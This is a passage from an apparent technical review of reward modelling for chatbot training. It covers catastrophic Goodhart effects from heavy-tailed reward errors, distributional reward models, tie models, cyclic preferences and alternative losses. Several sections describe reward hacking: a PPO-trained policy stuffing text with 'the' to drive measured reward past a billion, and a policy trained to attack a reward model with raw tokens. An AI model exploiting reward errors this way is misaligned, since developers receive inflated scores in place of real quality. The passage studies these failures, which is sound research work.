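| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 | 50,000 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality has a light tail, it hardly changes under these policies, because a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the starting model must have nearly the same average quality. So the measured reward can grow without limit while the chatbot hardly improves. A model with a maximum response length has only finitely many responses, so its reward can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but the argument still applies if the reward looks heavy-tailed up to sufficiently large values.

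A light-tailed error that is independent of quality does far less damage. The best policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward/β), which equals exp(quality/β) times exp(error/β), so training shifts quality and error separately. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 and the error with a standard deviation of 1, average quality rises by 4/β and average error by 1/β. Four-fifths of the gain in reward is therefore a gain in quality, however hard the developer optimises. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that true quality grows without limit as β falls, if quality has no upper bound and both quality and error are light-tailed and independent of each other.

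The independence condition is essential. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a variance of 4, and all other responses have no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to responses in the middle range with large positive errors, and as the score required for selection rises, average quality falls back to zero.

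Errors from BT misspecification probably depend on response quality. In the simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, for example, BT training underrated the responses with the highest average utility because people disagreed about those most. Such errors can still be harmful even if their distribution has a light tail.

### From theorem to trained models

Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N sampling with N from 1 to 65,536. They drew quality from a normal distribution or a slightly heavier-tailed one and tried five distributions for the error.

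- With normal errors, the quality of the selected response rose steadily with N.
- With lognormal errors or errors from Student's t-distribution, quality rose and then fell. In five of the six such cases the decline began at an N of roughly 100 to 1,000, and in the sixth it came much later.
- With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its average is infinite, quality never rose significantly above the starting level.

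Heavy-tailed errors thus harm even a method that uses only the order of the scores, because they put bad responses at the top. Suppose a reward model ranks everything correctly except for one response in 1,000, which it wrongly scores above all the others. It still orders at least 99.8% of random pairs correctly. But 39% of the time, best-of-500 sampling would draw at least one of these misranked responses and therefore choose one. Accuracy on pairs, the usual measure of a reward model, barely drops with this kind of error.

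Kwa and colleagues also trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They used a reward model to stand in for true quality and added a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The algorithm adjusted the KL penalty to hold the divergence near a target. Midway through training, the text was reasonable but had more "the"s than usual. Later it was full of them, and the measured reward passed a billion. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that clipping the rewards would have prevented this, but they point out that clipping can cause problems if the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as in share trading, because all losses beyond the clipping limit then count the same. The same would apply to responses whose harm ranges from trivial to catastrophic.

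The theorem shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, so real improvement is possible. They worry more about developers holding the KL divergence at a set level. The policy can then increase its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it loses little reward if its ordinary responses get worse.

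Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the original one. Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio first and then takes the logarithm, so a few enormous ratios dominate it. For the heavy tail in the table, the trick would produce divergences of 9.2, 11.5 and 13.8 at the three thresholds, so the penalty grows as the threshold rises. The best policy under this penalty gives no probability to responses with rewards below some cut-off. It weights the remaining responses in proportion to how far their rewards exceed the cut-off, whereas under a KL penalty the weight grows exponentially with reward.

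Zhang and colleagues prove that any fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the measured reward, for tails that shrink like exp(−(t/K)^θ) with any positive θ. For best-of-N sampling, the measured reward grows no faster than (log N)^(1/θ). With θ = 0.5, going from 100 samples to 10,000 can quadruple it. They conclude that best-of-N sampling is not prone to severe catastrophic Goodhart effects under such tails. This is consistent with the simulations, because all the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues used have tails too heavy for the theorem to cover. A limit on measured reward doesn't guarantee good responses, but in the experiment with transformed rewards, the stronger model's score levelled off under Rényi penalties instead of collapsing.

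### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's on the Llama texts. One outlier made it unclear whether Starling's scores on the random tokens were also approximately normal.

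Random sampling would miss a one-in-a-billion response, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, and the Llama model would almost never have written it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 from the Llama model and gain only about 0.02 in average reward, whereas the theorem describes enormous gains with little KL divergence. But the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is also light-tailed.

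Later evidence from ordinary text is similar. Zhang and colleagues write that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they had to create heavy tails artificially. They also trained a policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by feeding it raw token codes without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a normal distribution's. The attacked model's reward kept rising, while an independent reward model's score for the decoded text rose and then fell.

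That experiment shows that deliberate attacks can produce unusually high scores, but it doesn't show that the theorem's conditions hold in practice. A tail can be heavier than a normal distribution's without being heavy in the technical sense. The theorem also concerns the rewards of the starting model's responses, but the rewards in the experiment came from a policy that had already learned to look for exploits.

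### Has anyone traced a failure to the formula?

None of the studies discussed so far traces a failure of a trained language model to BT misspecification while ruling out other errors in the reward. Sun and colleagues used simulated labels that obey the BT model, Kwa and colleagues added the harmful error by hand, and Zhang and colleagues distorted the reward after fitting it. The sycophancy example by Shapira and colleagues shows that misspecification can reverse the sign that an audit of the labels predicts, but the example uses four hypothetical responses.

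Zhang and Ying's comparison of right and wrong link functions comes closest to a direct test, but it used simulated robots and didn't fully isolate the effect of the mismatch.

Trained chatbots fail in ways that resemble the theory. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that if a policy moves too far from its starting model, its true performance begins to fall even as the learned reward rises. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward model's errors in this result are light-tailed but depend on quality. Such errors could come from pooling labellers who disagree, which would be BT misspecification. They could equally come from too few labels, from mistakes that labellers share, or from a network that generalises poorly to text unlike its training data. True performance would fall in the same way in each case, so the fall doesn't identify the cause.

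## Which changes to the model or the labels help?

The best evidence is for training on labels that record more than which of two responses someone preferred. Evidence is weaker for using a new formula with ordinary labels, because those labels often lack the information the formula needs.

### A spread of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues drop the assumption that each response has one fixed score. In their method, distributional preference learning (DPL), the reward model outputs a distribution of scores, meant to show how a response's utility varies with the hidden context. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and treats the scores as normally distributed. The chance that a labeller prefers a to b is then

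Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The other version gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. Response a wins if a random draw from its distribution beats a random draw from b's. Both versions train on ordinary preference labels by making the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Choices can reveal a response's spread because a controversial response wins and loses some comparisons against almost any rival, which keeps its win rates close to 50%. A single pair can't show this, since doubling the difference in means and both standard deviations leaves the predicted win rate unchanged. For n responses to a prompt, the normal version has to estimate 2n − 2 unknowns from n(n − 1)/2 win rates, so it needs at least four responses with every pair compared. Most datasets have two responses per prompt, so the network has to estimate the spreads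 by pooling similar prompts.

The main experiment used HH-RLHF, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The prompts usually revealed which criterion the labeller had used, so the team had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then trained reward models from LLaMA-2-7B and tested them on 187 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. Each jailbreak came with one safe and one harmful response.

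| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Picks the more helpful response on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| BT | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| BT | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, normal, mean score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| DPL, normal, risk-averse score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, ten scores, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
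| DPL, ten scores, risk-averse score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The risk-averse score is the 1% quantile, the level that a response's score exceeds with 99% probability. For a normal distribution, it is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. A harmful answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 has a risk-averse score of −1.33, while a refusal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a score of 0.03 and ranks higher.

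All of the improvement comes from risk-averse scoring, because both DPL models preferred harmful responses more often than BT did when judged by their mean scores. With risk-averse scoring, the ten-score version preferred 25 harmful responses, clearly fewer than BT's 47. The normal version preferred 38, and a difference of nine pairs could easily be due to chance. Both risk-averse models were also about two points worse than BT at judging helpfulness.

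Using the quantile comes close to giving every labeller a veto. Suppose a piece of advice greatly helps 98% of users and mildly annoys the other 2%. The 1% quantile of its true utilities reflects only the annoyed users, so the advice loses to an answer that leaves it out. A developer may want this for instructions about explosives, but it would be a poor rule for information about student grants.

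DPL also estimates how much hidden context a dataset contains. It divides the variance of the mean scores between responses by the total variance, which includes the spread within each response. For the version with normally distributed scores, this ratio was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. The ten-score version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions correctly gave the mixture the lowest ratio, indicating the most hidden context, but their ratios for the same labels differ so much that a single ratio means little without another dataset for comparison.

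### Finding the pairs that divide people

Zhang and colleagues tested distributional reward models on the individual human labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. All the models they trained started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their version of the normal model, Mean-Var (KL), uses ties and strength of preference as well as wins and losses. It counts a score difference below 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. Training matches the predicted share of each label to the recorded share. The method also assumes that the more labellers declared a tie, the more strongly the two responses' scores are correlated, since labellers tend to judge similar responses alike.

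A classification model trained for HelpSteer2 predicts how many labellers would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. It flags a response as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely.

The table shows how accurately each model predicts all labellers' choices and how well it detects divided pairs, meaning those with significant preferences on both sides. The detection score is the chance that the model rates a random divided pair as more divided than a random pair on which labellers agreed, so guessing scores 0.5. For single-score models, a smaller reward gap counts as more divided.

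| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, MultiPref | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.683 | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| BT, all labels | 0.648 | 0.678 | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Single score from ratings, all labels | – | 0.675 | – | 0.481 |
| Normal, wins and losses only | 0.533 | 0.574 | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean-Var (KL) | 0.664 | 0.684 | 0.615 | 0.582 |
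| Classification (KL) | – | 0.659 | – | 0.648 |

Mean-Var (KL) is no more accurate than BT, but it is better at detecting divided pairs. If 11% of the 500 test pairs are strongly divided, as in MultiPref overall, each MultiPref detection figure has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference from BT is unlikely to be due to chance.

DPL, the normal model trained only on wins and losses, was barely more accurate than guessing on MultiPref here, although it matched BT on HH-RLHF. Mean-Var's richer labels are therefore the likeliest reason for its success, although it also models correlation between responses. We would need to compare it with a single-score model trained on the same ties and preference strengths to tell how much the distribution itself contributes.

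A detection score of 0.615 is also modest. Suppose 11% of pairs are strongly divided, and a detector's scores for divided and undivided pairs are each normally distributed with the same spread. A developer who removed the most suspicious tenth of the data would catch about 18% of the divided pairs, and four out of five removed pairs would not be divided.

The detector may do better on the prompts it rates most divisive. The team used the classification model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, by divisiveness and read the top 50. For 21 of them, some responses complied and others refused, and another 8 prompts were open to several readings. Counting such prompts in a random sample would show how much better than chance this is.

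Zhang and colleagues point out that training such a detector costs less than collecting several labels for every pair. But the detector must be trained on pairs that have several labels each, and MultiPref alone contains 40,000 labels.

### Quantiles and diffusion

A reward model can also output a fixed set of quantiles, such as the scores that a response exceeds with 90%, 50% and 10% probability. This doesn't require assuming that the distribution is normal. Wang and colleagues report that separately predicted quantiles can cross, so that the 10% quantile ends up above the 20% one. They also report that estimates are unstable in the tails, which a risk-averse score depends on.

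A diffusion reward model avoids assuming a fixed shape for the distribution of scores. It keeps the 7.5-billion-parameter language model from an existing reward model, FsfairX, frozen and replaces the layer that outputs the score with a diffusion network of 12 million parameters. By default, it draws 32 samples, refining each in ten steps, and averages them. One version was trained on 569,000 examples rated on up to 19 attributes, and the other on 273,000 preference pairs.

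The table shows average scores over six tests from five benchmarks, and the same average without RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. All the models have about 8 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Output | Average of six | Average without RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | One score, from 19 attributes | 62.3 | 61.9 |
| FsfairX | One score | 64.3 | 63.1 |
| QRM | Quantiles | 64.1 | 64.7 |
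| URM | Normal distribution | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| Diffusion, trained on ratings | Samples | 66.2 | 63.9 |
| Diffusion, trained on pairs | Samples | 65.8 | 63.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | One score | 76.9 | 76.0 |

Wang and colleagues describe the comparison with ArmoRM and QRM as matched in data and base model, and credit the diffusion network with the gain. The match with QRM is doubtful because QRM's name indicates a Llama 3.1 base, while the diffusion model uses Llama 3. The comparison with FsfairX keeps the same language model but changes both the training data and the output. The gain over FsfairX is 1.9 points, of which 1.3 comes from RMB. With RMB left out of the average, QRM and URM both score higher than the diffusion models. Wang and colleagues also chose the diffusion network's settings on RewardBench v2, one of the tests in the average.

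Skywork-Reward-V2 outputs a single score and leads by more than ten points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest single-score models train on tens of millions of preferences. So at present, the amount and quality of training data affect scores on these benchmarks far more than the form of the output does.

Diffusion makes scoring slower, at 64 milliseconds per response compared with 39 for FsfairX and 48 for QRM. The version trained on ratings also needs many samples, since its RewardBench v2 score drops from 65.6 to 56.5 with only one.

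The version trained on preference pairs still relies on the BT model. Its loss includes a BT term on the denoised rewards, so training fits the network to the choices through a logistic curve.

### Back to one number

Standard reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling need one number per response, so a developer who trains a distributional reward model still has to choose how to summarise each predicted distribution. Taking the mean discards what the model learned about disagreement. Wang and colleagues used the mean as the reward when they trained a policy from Tulu 3 8B, an open language model. The policy scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 73.6 with FsfairX as the reward and 71.5 with ArmoRM. They got this small gain without including the predicted spread in the reward.

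They did use the spread in best-of-N selection, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each mean. Accuracy rose in every setting, but by only 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points.

The spread looks more useful when the system may decline to choose. Wang and colleagues discarded the 30% of RMB helpfulness pairs whose two predicted distributions were hardest to tell apart, and accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. But a single-score model can also decline when the reward gap is small, and that might work just as well on both easy and hard pairs. Without a comparison between the two methods, the result isn't evidence for predicting distributions instead of single scores.

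Before giving the policy any reward, a developer could also act on disagreement by dropping prompts that divide annotators or by training the policy to ask a clarifying question. Zhang and colleagues suggest handling such cases separately but leave policy training to future work. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured which responses their reward models scored higher, but did not train a chatbot on the risk-averse scores either.

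### Letting labellers declare a tie

Statisticians dropped the forced choice long ago. In 1967, Rao and Kupper added a threshold α to the BT model, so that a labeller names a winner only if the difference seems large enough:

- P(a preferred) = σ(reward gap − α)
- P(b preferred) = σ(−reward gap − α)
- P(tie) = whatever remains.

With α = 0.5, two equally good responses tie 24% of the time. At a reward gap of 2, the better response wins 82% of the time, loses 8% and ties 11%. Davidson's 1970 model gives a tie a weight proportional to the geometric mean of the two responses' strengths (the exponentials of their scores). Under his model, the labels that aren't ties follow the BT model exactly.

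*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) adds the Rao-Kupper threshold to DPO. The ordinary DPO loss must treat a tied pair as a win for one response, so it keeps pushing their rewards apart. The new loss pulls the rewards of a tied pair together if they differ and leaves them unchanged if they are equal.

They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on sets of 20,000 pairs with 0 to 30% ties, and report more accurate preferences than DPO on held-out pairs and RewardBench. A pair counted as a tie when GPT-4 had given both responses the same quality score, so the experiment doesn't show what human ties would add. The new method also beat DPO on data without ties, so some of its advantage must come from the threshold itself, which makes the loss require a larger gap on every decided pair.

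A tie option helps separate indifference from disagreement in the labels, but a reward model with a single tie threshold α loses that distinction. Suppose half the labellers call two soup recipes a tie and the rest split evenly between them. Suppose also that labellers split evenly between a full answer and a refusal about household chemicals, and nobody calls a tie. The best reward gap is zero for both pairs, so with one α the model must predict the same tie rate for both. To represent the difference, it would need a threshold or a spread that depends on the pair.

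### Preferences that go round in circles

A reward model can represent cycles if it gives each response more than one number. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose such a general preference model. In its smallest form, each response has two numbers, p and q, and the log odds that labellers prefer a to b are

p_a × q_b − q_a × p_b.

If q is 1 for every response, this reduces to p_a − p_b, the BT model. Condorcet's cycle needs both numbers. If the three responses are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 0.89, with p and q as coordinates, each response beats the next with log odds of 0.69, which is the 67% win rate that BT can't reproduce.

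With enough numbers per response, the general preference model can fit any table of choice probabilities, provided none is exactly 0 or 1. It also needs fairly little compute, because it processes each response once, or 32 times for 32 responses. The usual alternative is a network that takes two responses together and predicts the winner. That network can also represent cycles, but it has to run 496 times to compare every pair among 32 responses, and its prediction may change when the two responses swap places. The general preference model's formula guarantees that swapping them only reverses the sign of the log odds.

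Zhang and colleagues report that their model was nearly perfectly accurate on a set of cyclic preferences they compiled, where BT did no better than guessing. BT has to fail on such data, so this shows that the new model can represent cycles, but not how often that ability is needed. They also report that it consistently beat BT on RewardBench, which compares one preferred response with one rejected response. A single pair can't form a cycle, so that gain probably comes from the model's greater flexibility. On tests such as AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark, policies trained on the new model's output also did better than policies trained with BT models.

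If preferences form a cycle, no response is best, and training needs a different goal. Raheja and Pochhi's survey includes Nash learning as a method for such intransitive preferences. The method treats training as a game between two policies, each trained to produce responses that labellers would prefer to the other's. The solution is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

For Condorcet's cycle, that policy produces each response a third of the time. In the earlier example with two camps, it always produces a, which a majority prefers to each alternative. BT training ranks b first in that example. Adding a response that everybody ranks just below a changes the Borda count but not the policy's output.

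Nash learning does not help the minority, however. Without a KL penalty, the trained model would produce only the more popular of two responses, even if labellers split 51–49. Training also still scores each response with one number, its average chance of beating the opponent's responses. This score is a Borda count over those responses, so it changes as the opponent improves.

### Other losses and other curves

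Heavy-tailed noise compresses large reward gaps, and a shortage of labels inflates them. The remedies for the two problems pull in opposite directions.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, deals with inflated gaps. Raheja and Pochhi write its loss as (z − 1)², where z is the preferred response's implicit reward in DPO minus the rejected response's. If a share p of labellers prefer a to b, the average loss is

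p(z − 1)² + (1 − p)(z + 1)²,

which is lowest at z = 2p − 1. The gap can't exceed 1 even if every label agrees. Another loss in their survey, from a method called SLiC-HF, is max(0, 1 − z), which stops pushing once the gap reaches 1. The table compares the best gap under these losses with BT and with the older variant in which labellers answer at random 10% of the time.

| Labellers who prefer a | BT | BT with 10% random answers | IPO | SLiC-HF |
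|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.61 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 95% | 2.94 | unlimited | 0.9 | 1 |
| 100% | unlimited | unlimited | 1 | 1 |

SLiC-HF treats every majority alike, whether the split is 60–40 or unanimous. Allowing for random answers in the model corrects for the way they shrink the estimated score gaps, but the estimates then become infinite at lower levels of agreement.

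IPO keeps the gaps finite but doesn't change whose preferences determine the ranking. If labellers compare every pair equally often, the scores that minimise its squared loss are a linear function of the Borda count. In the two-camp example, the scores are 0.13 for a, 0.27 for b and −0.40 for c, so b still comes first. IPO also implies a linear link function, so if 80% prefer a to b and 80% prefer b to c, it predicts that 110% will prefer a to c.

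Bounded gaps don't protect against a wrong label on an extreme pair either. In the earlier example, with 1,000 ordinary pairs one point apart in severity and one mislabelled pair 100 points apart, the mistake cut BT's penalty for harm from 1 to 0.54. When the same one-weight reward is fitted with the squared loss, the mistake cuts the weight from 0.46 to 0.03. Even a correct label on that pair cuts it to 0.05, because the loss penalises gaps larger than 1. Allowing for 10% random answers works much better here, because the bad label can be treated as a random answer. The weight is 1.13 with or without the bad label. That is somewhat above the true value, because labellers in this example don't answer ordinary pairs at random.

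Zhang and Ying avoid choosing a curve by using only the sign of each majority vote, which worked well in their simulations. They assume that a larger difference in return makes a labeller more likely to choose the better option, and that the curve is smooth and symmetrical. The drawback is that the method needs many labels. In their bound on the error, the part due to voting shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons per training step, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of parameters in the policy, so it is about 300 times larger for a policy with a billion parameters than for one with 10,000. The error may be smaller in practice, but labellers would still have to judge new output at every step.

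### Several kinds of labeller

Mixture models give each type of labeller a separate set of scores instead of assuming a single population. Training alternates between estimating each labeller's type from their choices and refitting each type's scores, giving more weight to the labellers who probably belong to it. Raheja and Pochhi mention a version of DPO that works this way.

The first step needs several labels from the same person. Suppose there are two equally common types of people, and on a certain kind of pair one type picks the clinical answer 90% of the time and the other 20%. Someone who picks the clinical answer once has an 82% chance of belonging to the first type. After three such choices, the chance is 99%. With anonymous labels, a developer can use only one choice per person.

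There is little evidence that modelling different types of user helps with real disagreement. In their study of diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues noted that earlier work on personalised and group-aware reward models had used invented users, with researchers choosing both the users' tastes and how common each taste was. Shirali and colleagues' method for learning the average across types also relied on invented users. A model that recovers types its designers put into the data may not find such distinct types among real people.

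Even with a perfect mixture model, a developer must choose between training a separate policy for each type, which requires finding out every user's type, and combining the types' scores into one reward. To combine the scores, the developer has to choose explicit weights for the types, whereas BT training combines their preferences through an implicit vote.

### Asking labellers for more

Some quantities stay hidden however many ordinary labels a developer collects. The table lists changes to data collection that would reveal them.

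| Change | What it reveals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels on each pair | How often labellers agree | Twice as many labels per pair |
| Four labels on each pair | Whether disagreement is spread evenly or concentrated on some pairs | Four times as many |
| Ties and strength of preference | The average gap and its spread for a single pair | People use scales differently |
| A stated criterion | Which question a label answers | A separate judgement for each criterion |
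| One person judging all three pairs among three responses | Whether a cycle comes from one person or from pooling | Three labels spent on one prompt |
| Comparing batches of responses | Whether rare large losses outweigh common small gains | Much more reading per label |

The first section described two situations in which labellers agree 73% of the time. In one, 84% prefer the better response on every pair. In the other, they are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. A third label on each pair can't distinguish these, because the chance that three labellers all agree depends only on how often two of them do. With four labels, a two-against-two split occurs on 11% of pairs in the first situation and 20% in the second. About 300 pairs with four labels each would tell them apart, which is a small addition to a dataset of tens of thousands of pairs. Identifying which pairs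 divide people takes many more labels.

Asking labellers how strongly they prefer a response can replace some of those extra labellers. When labels split 50–50, the average score difference is zero whether people have strong preferences or hardly any. Under the cut-offs in Mean-Var (KL), if the score difference has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, 68% of labels will be ties and almost none will be significant preferences. If the standard deviation is 3, only 13% will be ties and 62% will be significant preferences. The share of each label can therefore be used to estimate the spread, which wins and losses on one pair can't. This requires labellers to apply roughly the same cut-offs, and earlier evidence on safety ratings suggests that they don't quite.

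Numerical ratings have the same weakness, but how a developer uses them matters. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on all annotators' ratings to predict a single score was no better than BT at detecting pairs that divided annotators. The classification model, which predicts the share of annotators who give each rating, was the best detector in the table.

Recording whether each label judged helpfulness or harmlessness produced the largest improvement in the HH-RLHF experiment. BT trained only on helpfulness labels picked the more helpful response 72.6% of the time, over four percentage points more than any model trained on the mixture. BT trained only on harmlessness labels preferred 3.7% of the jailbroken responses. No distributional method came close to either figure. Neither model is usable alone, so a developer has to combine them, for instance with a rule that first rejects harmful answers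 and then ranks the rest by helpfulness. Under this rule, unlike a weighted sum, helpfulness can't make up for harm.

More criteria may help further. When Wang and colleagues trained diffusion models on datasets of similar size, the one trained with 19 criteria scored 63.9 on RewardBench v2 and the one trained with 5 scored 54.6. The 19 criteria also came from more varied sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their number.

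Having one person judge every pair among three responses supplies the linked choices that mixture models and tests for cycles need. Asking for a ranking is quicker, but it can't show whether the person's pairwise choices would have formed a cycle. Rankings do allow voting rules that pairwise shares don't support. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that score a response by its place in each labeller's ranking, only the Borda count can be computed from pairwise shares, so counting first places, for example, requires rankings.

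Zhang and Ying have labellers compare the average quality of two batches of runs. This helps with the earlier case of a model that can answer at once or check its work, where the quick answer is slightly better on 80% of problems and useless on the rest. Labellers who compare single answers choose the checked one 20% of the time. If they compare five quick answers with five checked ones and correctly judge which set is better overall, they choose the checked set 67% of the time, because at least one of five quick answers is usually useless. Zhang and Ying recommend keeping batches small because people may not be able to average a large one accurately.
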